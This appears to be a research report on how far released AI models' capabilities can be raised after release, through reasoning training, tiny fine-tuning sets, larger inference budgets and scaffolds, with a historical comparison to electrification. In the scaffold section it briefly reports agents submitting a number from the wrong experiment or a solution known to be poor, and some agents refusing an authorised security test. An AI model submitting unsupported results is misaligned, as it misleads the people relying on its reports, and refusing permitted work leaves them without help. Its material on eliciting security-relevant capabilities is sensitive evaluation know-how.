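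Epoch AI estimates, from comparisons between pairs of models, that reasoning training is worth about ten times the training compute. On GPQA's hardest questions, o1 scored about as well as a GPT model without reasoning training would have with nine times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a developer who, instead of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

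Part of this gain comes from longer answers rather than from the training itself. Epoch AI separated the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, on the unconfirmed assumption that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, a total gain of 10 times would mean a factor of about 3 from each. The factor for training may also include some effect of length, because even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

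The benefit was broad but uneven. The reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had such pairs. They showed little advantage in writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, probably because a program can check the answers.

### Large gains from very little data

Outsiders have produced some of these gains in models that were already public, with very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, each with a worked line of reasoning from a Google reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school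 students, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, rose from 84.0 to 92.6 percent. When the researchers also inserted the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, so that it continued, it solved 17 of the AIME problems.

The training run took little computation, but finding the right examples took more work. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 by filtering for quality, difficulty and variety. With 1,000 questions picked at random from the pool, the model solved 11 AIME problems. With the whole pool it solved 16, but training took more than 50 times as much computation. With so few problems, a difference of one or two means little.

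Only 54 percent of the worked answers in the training set were correct, so the model probably learned how to work through problems rather than the solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had already seen a lot of reasoning during pre-training, and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also takes the result as a sign that reasoning is latent in pre-trained weights.

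Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the data further, to a single problem, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Reinforcement learning on that problem raised the MATH500 score of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems.

One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model already gave 12.7 in 58 percent of its attempts, so it can hardly have learned new mathematics from the problem. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Within 100 steps the model matched the key almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. The model wrote 1,024 solutions at each step,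 so training on one example still required more than a million attempts.

Much of the improvement had little to do with reasoning. Before this training, the model answered one test problem by repeating a stray word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues raised its score to 63.4 percent by encouraging more varied output, without rewarding correct answers, so about 27 of the 38 points required no information about which answers were right. They attribute a large part of the gain to better formatting, both for some single examples and for the full set. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, one example raised the score only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent.

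The original 36 percent was thus far below what the weights could do. Similar low-effort methods may also work outside mathematics. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that training on a specially constructed problem worked better than training on larger sets.

### Counting successes over many attempts

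These results bear on the dispute over whether further training uncovers abilities or adds them. Researchers usually investigate it with a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k for a large k which problems it can solve at all.

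*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reasoning training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

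A trained model can beat its base model at pass@1 but lose to it at pass@256. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training raises A to 90 percent but reduces B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily declined. The problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it might have produced them itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reasoning training makes a model more reliable within the range of problems its base model can solve but does not extend that range.

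Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could clearly judge six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and it had solved five of them with valid reasoning at least once. They found the same crossover in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

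Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tried. Since s1 also learned from a stronger model, this makes the usual interpretation of s1 less certain. Its 1,000 examples may have activated an ability the base model already had, as Muennighoff and colleagues believe, or taught it part of a new one. Comparing pass@k before and after the fine-tuning could help to decide between the two.

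### Replies that depend on the base model

Later measurements differ on whether training narrows a model's range. In a small experiment with Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They still conclude that the model already had the knowledge before training, partly because faulty and sound reasoning were no easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity afterward. The pass@256 of 94.5 percent before training supports that conclusion for most of the problems, but not for the few that the model solved only after training.

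In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at which words the training changes. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed. Substitutions at about 4 percent of positions raised the score to 18.4 percent. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain.

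The base model could therefore do nearly all of the work once something else had made a few decisions for it. But those decisions were not simply the choices to which it already gave the highest probability. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a sampling method that favours answers the base model is already likely to produce, its AIME scores did not consistently improve. If training only made likely answers more likely, that method should have recovered much more of the gain.

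Other work from 2026 replaces the choice between revealing and creating with a question about the starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, begin with the usual form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its base. If p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives y with a probability proportional to

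p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Suppose the base model gives a certain wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one, and the reward is 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one only if e^(1/β) is greater than 1,000, which requires β to be below about 0.145. An answer whose probability is exactly zero would stay at zero for any β.

However, language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so a probability of exactly zero is rare. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a limited budget of attempts and computation, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within that range more frequent, and creates one if it extends the range. In practice the penalty may matter less than the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their single-example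 training, which is weak enough to let even an extremely rare answer become the dominant one. But the model has to write that answer at least once during training before a reward can reinforce it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal version of this argument, in which no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

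A model may nevertheless be capable of each part of a solution that it never produces as a whole. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can strengthen the parts until the model combines them into reasoning that was absent before. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested when this works, using one operation that moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and another that adds three to the first digit. Qu trained small models on one or both operations, and some also trained on examples that combined them. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on combined problems.

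| Model and earlier training | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one operation | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 100 combined examples | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 300 combined examples | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |

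Qwen3-1.7B could perform each operation perfectly, but without examples that combined them, it never solved a whole problem and learned nothing from reinforcement learning. With 100 combined examples, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300, it was already good, and reinforcement learning improved pass@1 more than pass@64, closer to the pattern Yue and colleagues had described. Reinforcement learning thus extended the model's range when it started with occasional success, and mostly improved its reliability when it was already good.

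Gemma-3-1B improved even though it had failed every test problem in 64 attempts. Qu traced the improvement to the training set, where the model had solved 6 of 2,000 problems at least once before training began. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

### What each view implies for a ceiling

If reasoning training only reveals abilities the base model already has, evaluators can estimate the limit of that training in advance. They would measure the base model's pass@k with many attempts and treat the result as the most that training could make reliable. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all of them left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A model could therefore have a great deal of latent capability even if training added no new abilities.

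The ceiling would hold only for training that uses nothing from outside the model. Distillation can raise a model above it, and each new generation of models provides better teachers. Someone could fine-tune a 2024 model on the reasoning of a 2026 model, which no pass@k measurement made at the older model's release could have taken into account. The estimate of the ceiling also depends on k, since more attempts nearly always produce a few more solutions.

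If training can create abilities, a base model's repeated failure at a problem sets no firm limit on what further training can achieve. A developer could train in stages, so that what the model learns in one stage makes the next set of problems solvable. How far the model could improve would then depend on the developer's money, data and patience.

Qu's account implies a different forecast for each task. If a base model sometimes succeeds at a task, outsiders can probably make it reliable at low cost soon after its release. If it knows the parts but never combines them, a small set of examples may be enough to get it to do so. If it lacks one of the parts, somebody has to supply that knowledge first, which usually costs more. This would help explain why the curves in *Prescriptive Scaling* rose in mathematics but barely moved on tests of knowledge.

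The evidence for such forecasts is still thin. The models in Qu's experiment had fewer than two billion parameters and worked on an artificial task, and it is unclear whether measuring the parts separately predicts anything that pass@k does not. For a dangerous task, even one success in hundreds of attempts is a warning that further training could make the model reliable. A complete failure is harder to interpret. Three of Qu's models could perform both operations separately but failed every test problem in 64 attempts. The same training raised one of them to about 50 percent and did nothing for the other two.

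## What tools, scaffolds and extra inference compute add

A released model can achieve more without further training if people give it better tools, a better scaffold or more time to work. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. They divide these gains into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

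Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each task. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has only 4 billion parameters, but it matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines several of its own draft answers into better ones. Similarly, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

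Systems gain comes from the tools, prompts and scaffolds around a model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on a frontier model do little to extend what it can do, but a few extend it considerably. They point to Google DeepMind's Big Sleep and to an elaborate scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in autumn 2025. Developing a scaffold takes skill and money, but once the method is public, anyone can copy it.

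Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers do not have. A government could let a model practise attacks on a classified simulation of a computer network. Outsiders can hardly measure such gains. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey's thousandfold gain from specialised data as evidence that asset gains could be large. But Davidson and colleagues themselves doubted that figure, and it did not involve secret data.

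Real systems usually combine several kinds of gain. For example, an agent that looks for security flaws needs tools to recognise a flaw and enough inference compute to search a large body of code and try many attacks.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR made an early measurement of systems gain in March 2024. It had advised evaluators to leave a safety margin for later enhancements and wanted to estimate roughly how much a modest further effort could add.

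METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups that it expected to be moderately easy for the agents of the time. The tasks included solving a programming puzzle, repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game and looking up the answer to a science question. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60 percent of the score. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

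METR started with the GPT-4 base model in a very simple scaffold that let it run Python code and system commands. This agent solved 5 percent of the tasks. In the same scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, solved 30 percent. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold in three steps:

1. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in method for calling tools.
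2. It added tools for browsing the web, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning.
3. It had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a reward model picked the best one. For the reward model, METR fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The final agent solved 38 percent. The extra 8 points were not statistically significant, since each of the two scores had a 6-point margin of error. OpenAI's post-training had improved the results about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold, and METR's own work added about a third as much. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

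METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work. It still expected "substantial headroom to remain", and it gave reasons why its figures might be too high or too low.

These gains may be too high because of how METR chose the tasks. It included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in the group, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. A better prompt would have raised the base model's 5 percent and reduced the gain from OpenAI's training, but it would not have changed the 8 points from METR's own work.

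However, few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. OpenAI had probably put less work into dangerous abilities than into ordinary assistance, so those abilities might still be easy to improve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only in a limited way, through OpenAI's public service, and METR skipped obvious techniques such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It had also put more work into its GPT-4 agents than its GPT-3.5 agents, which would exaggerate the difference between the two generations of models and make the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

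Later events suggest that METR's estimate was too low, at least for training, though it holds up better for scaffolds. Six months after the experiment, OpenAI introduced o1, whose reasoning training went far beyond anything METR could have done through a public fine-tuning service.

### Larger budgets for the same model

METR's agents no longer benefited from more tokens once they had used 500,000 on a task. Recent models can make use of far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how far scores rise when evaluators raise the token limit. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

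They tested three generations of models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold. When a model's notes grew too long for it to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older ones with a summary, a technique called compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table gives the average improvement over the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

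| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
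| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but the experiment less than doubled the token budgets there because evaluators already allow large ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, however, a budget about 600 times as large barely changed the score. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

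Part of the improvement also depends on someone knowing the right answer. In half of the runs, the model received feedback from the scaffold on whether each submission was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even in the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, but a real user would not know which of several answers to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. This caveat matters less in computer security, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked.

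The gains in security were also among the slowest to level off as models used more tokens. On 71 security exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. For the newest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at 80 percent reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

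Success rates tend to rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget grows by the same factor. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this pattern in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at single tasks. Each task takes a model a fairly predictable number of tokens, so each increase in the budget lets it complete another group of tasks. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that worry evaluators most.

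Extra inference can be converted roughly into the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) used for other enhancements. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute to get the same performance. If someone multiplies the inference compute by I, then

CEG ≈ I^(1/1.4)

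Ten times the inference compute is then equivalent to about 5 times the training compute, and a hundred times is equivalent to about 27. By this formula, the increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens has a CEG of about 8.5. The formula works only while more tokens still help. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off in every period it studied, and that the trade-off between inference and training compute varied between tasks.

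Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations solved harder problems and solved them more consistently, though their token savings were less consistent. Tests with a small budget can miss much of this progress. On the security exercises, the trend in AISI's time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The gap between what a model does in a small-budget test and what the same model can do with a large budget has thus probably been widening, at least in security.

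### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can alter a score more than changing the budget. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published research papers and asked them to reproduce specific results. They ran three models, each in its developer's own coding agent (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic) and in two open-source scaffolds.

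| Model | Developer's own agent | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Two patterns in the logs may partly explain this. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 got 56 percent of its answers by looking at an image of a graph, compared with 1 percent in Codex, where it usually read the numbers from the program's output. Agents also succeeded more often when they fixed the specific fault in a broken program (95 percent) than when they rewrote the program from scratch (68 percent), and CORE-Agent led to more rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.4 found broken links to its data that it could have repaired, but it instead searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

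The 44-point difference for GPT-5.4 is a poor measure of latent capability, because it mainly shows how much a badly matched scaffold can hurt performance. It is more relevant to compare the developer's own agent with the best alternative. In this study, an outsider could have gained 8 points, or three of the 39 tasks, by replacing Anthropic's agent for Opus 4.6 with another scaffold, but could have gained nothing by replacing OpenAI's agent for GPT-5.4. Some runs also used different amounts of reasoning, so the scaffold may not account for all 8 points.

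However, different scaffolds solve different tasks. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, each of the 39 tasks was solved by at least one scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an older model, GPT-4o, on 300 faults in real software. The best of five scaffolds fixed 147 of them, and the five together fixed 184. *ReCreate* treats the 37 additional fixes as evidence of what a better scaffold could achieve. Some are probably luck, since five runs of the best scaffold would also have fixed more faults than one.

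In February, METR (2026) found no significant difference in time horizons between two commercial coding agents and two scaffolds that evaluators use, even though the commercial agents have had far more engineering work. It tested them on its own software tasks. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them. When METR resampled the results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent.

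Companies design Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could make both products moderately better at its tasks. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

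*AgencyBench* (2026) found the opposite for the same model, Opus 4.5. It did 20.5 percent better in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents than in the benchmark's general-purpose scaffold, though the test used only ten scenarios. Different baselines may also explain some of the disagreement, because METR had years of practice with its scaffolds and a new benchmark's default scaffold may be easier to beat.

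On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less than it used to. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which it groups together, scores ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8 percent, almost as high as a far more elaborate one.

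The narrowing is smaller when measured by failures. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed 30 percent of the older model's failures and 16 percent of the newer models'. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar trend when it compared the best outside scaffolds with a minimal one. The advantage of the best scaffolds was greatest in late 2024, at almost 40 percent, and had shrunk by late 2025. Until then, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold had not caught up with the best agent of the previous generation. AISI does not know whether scaffolds are losing their value, the benchmark has become too easy, or people need more time to build good scaffolds for new models.

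Outside programming, the choice of scaffold can still make a large difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Claude Opus 4.7's score on general research questions differed by 28 points between scaffolds. However, the experiment turned reasoning off for every model to save money, so a scaffold that forces the model to plan first may have made up for an ability that Anthropic had already trained into Opus. The basic scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure.

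In late 2025, researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built ARTEMIS, a computer-security scaffold in which one model directs others and a separate part checks their findings. They compared it with existing agents and human professionals in an authorised test of a real network. Clark reports in *Import AI 438* that ARTEMIS performed at the level of the professionals and clearly outdid the existing scaffolds. He concludes that current models are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". However, some of the existing agents refused the task, so part of ARTEMIS's lead over them reflects those refusals rather than a difference in ability.

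### How scaffold techniques end up in the next model

Developers watch what works in scaffolds and train it into later models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) traces several cases of this shift from a system of several parts to a single model.

Chain of thought is the best-known example of a prompting technique that was later trained into a model. Users had to prompt for it until OpenAI trained o1 to reason that way by default. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that other prompting techniques, such as having the model read a question twice, could also be trained into models.

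An older example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 played the board game Go using two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that judged positions, and a program that searched through possible continuations. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and learned without any human games. After three days of training on 4 specialised chips, it beat the original, which had trained for months on 48, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero still used a separate search program, so developers can build one part of a system into the network and leave another outside it.

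Compaction may also be moving from scaffolds into training. McFadyen and colleagues added it to their models from outside, but OpenAI had already begun to train for it. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model, released in November 2025, as the company's first natively trained for compaction. Developers may also train their models on a competitor's scaffold. In *AgencyBench*, two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, did 10.6 and 8.6 percent better in Anthropic's toolkit than in the general-purpose scaffold, possibly because their developers had optimised them for that toolkit.

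As models absorb these techniques, old scaffolds become less useful or even get in the way. In an example from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when its context window was nearly full, so engineers made the scaffold clear the window at intervals. According to the report, the assumption that the model needed this no longer held with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to consider what they can remove from a scaffold as models improve.

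Absorption makes comparisons between generations easy to misread, because it can shrink a scaffold's gains on newer models without changing its gains on older ones. Suppose a planning scaffold adds 15 points to a 2024 model, and the developer then trains its 2026 model to plan. The scaffold may add only 2 points to the new model, so a chart of scaffold gains would show a steep decline, even though the scaffold still adds 15 points to the 2024 model. The narrowing range on SWE-bench is therefore some evidence of how much newer models can still gain from today's scaffolds, but very little evidence of how much older models could have gained when they were released.

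### How much headroom is left after good training

One argument that little headroom remains is that developers now train models before release with reinforcement learning on large numbers of agent tasks, which rewards whatever way of working succeeds. A model that has practised planning, using tools and correcting its mistakes needs less help from a scaffold. METR's 2024 result gives this some support, since OpenAI's training added about three times as many points as METR's scaffolds. So does its 2026 comparison, in which products with large engineering teams did no better than simple loops. If expert companies with a strong commercial motive cannot beat a basic scaffold at software tasks, a lone outsider probably cannot beat it by much either.

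However, both experiments used particular kinds of tasks and fixed budgets. Training teaches a model to work well within the compute the developer allowed, but doesn't necessarily show what the model could do with 20 times as much. AISI's results on security tasks suggest that a patient user can get a good deal more. AISI also says its own tests may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not use the maximum inference compute and does not always build a special scaffold.

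Training is also uneven across subjects. Coding agents earn their developers a lot of money, and a program can check whether code works, so models get much more practice at programming than at running a shop or managing a long negotiation. Scaffolds could still help considerably in areas with less training. They may also keep helping as models improve. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple additions lose value as models improve, but that complex systems with many steps and tools can gain value because stronger models use them better. The 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 fits this argument, but the SWE-bench tests do not.

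Experience at Anthropic partly supports both views. Engineers there tried to get Claude to design web pages and to build complete applications on its own. Better prompts and scaffolds raised its performance well above the starting point and then stopped helping, so Claude seemed to have reached its limit. The team then tried a new structure with several agents. A plateau with one scaffold design may show only that people have run out of ideas for improving that design.

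On balance, the evidence suggests that a new scaffold adds only a few points to a recent, well-trained model's score on programming tasks with ordinary budgets. Larger gains may still be possible with large inference budgets, and on kinds of tasks that developers have not trained the model for. Evaluators can roughly estimate the gains on these neglected tasks by assuming that, with enough effort, someone could make the model as good at them as it already is at programming tasks that take a person equally long. This probably overestimates what most users will achieve, but it could be too low for someone with a secret asset, or for a task at which the model is naturally better than it is at programming.

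## How long earlier technologies took to spread, and how AI compares

Someone who finds a good scaffold can publish it the same day, but a bank or hospital may need years to put it to use. Economists and historians have measured similar delays for electricity, cars, computers and dozens of other inventions. Most of their studies track how long known uses took to spread. The history of electric power also shows how long people took to discover better uses, which is closer to the question of how long a released model holds abilities that nobody has unlocked.

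### Why useful applications come late

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, serves many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Longer lists run from the waterwheel to the laser. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

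In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". Before electric motors can make cloth cheaper, a mill owner has to decide where to put them, find looms that suit them and teach the workers a new routine. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the connection between these efforts an innovational complementarity. Better motors make it more worthwhile to design new looms, and better looms make it more worthwhile to improve the motors.

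The same connection gives each side a reason to wait. A loom maker who designs a machine for electric drive bears the whole cost, but part of the benefit goes to motor makers and mills. If the motor makers reason the same way, both sides invest less than would be best for them together. In 1904, about two decades after the first electric motors entered factories, the engineer F. B. Duncan was still calling for machine tools designed around the motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites a 1928 textbook that described such designs as only a trend.

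### Electric motors in American factories

The economist Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. By then, companies had been buying computers for decades with little visible effect on national productivity figures, and David argued that electric power had been similarly slow to raise productivity.

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. Devine gives the share of electric motors in the total capacity for driving factory machinery:

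| Year | Share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Motors thus needed about 35 years to reach half of the total.

At first, electric motors only replaced the steam engine. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The first mills to buy motors kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

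Engineers then tried smaller motors. In group drive, each motor turned a short shaft that served a few related machines. In unit drive, every machine had its own motor and needed no shafts. Owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and extend the building without stopping production. The saving in power mattered much less than the new arrangement, because fuel or electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

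Most owners nevertheless waited until the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. When investment picked up in the 1920s, owners could design new plants for unit drive from the start. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

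Changes in the labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to keep experienced workers and organise their time better. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. If they are right, the long delay was partly due to conditions in one country, and the next technology may not take as long.

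### Discovering unit drive and adopting it

Devine's account lets us separate two delays that the adoption shares combine. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued for group drive, and by early 1892 a General Electric plant was using 43 motors to turn short shafts in its workshops. The next year, a General Electric salesman offered a South Carolina textile mill 17 motors for groups of machines, while his competitors proposed to turn the old kind of long shaft. The mill accepted his bid even though it was the most expensive. By 1895 some engineers wanted a motor on every tool, an idea that Crocker and his co-authors called extreme.

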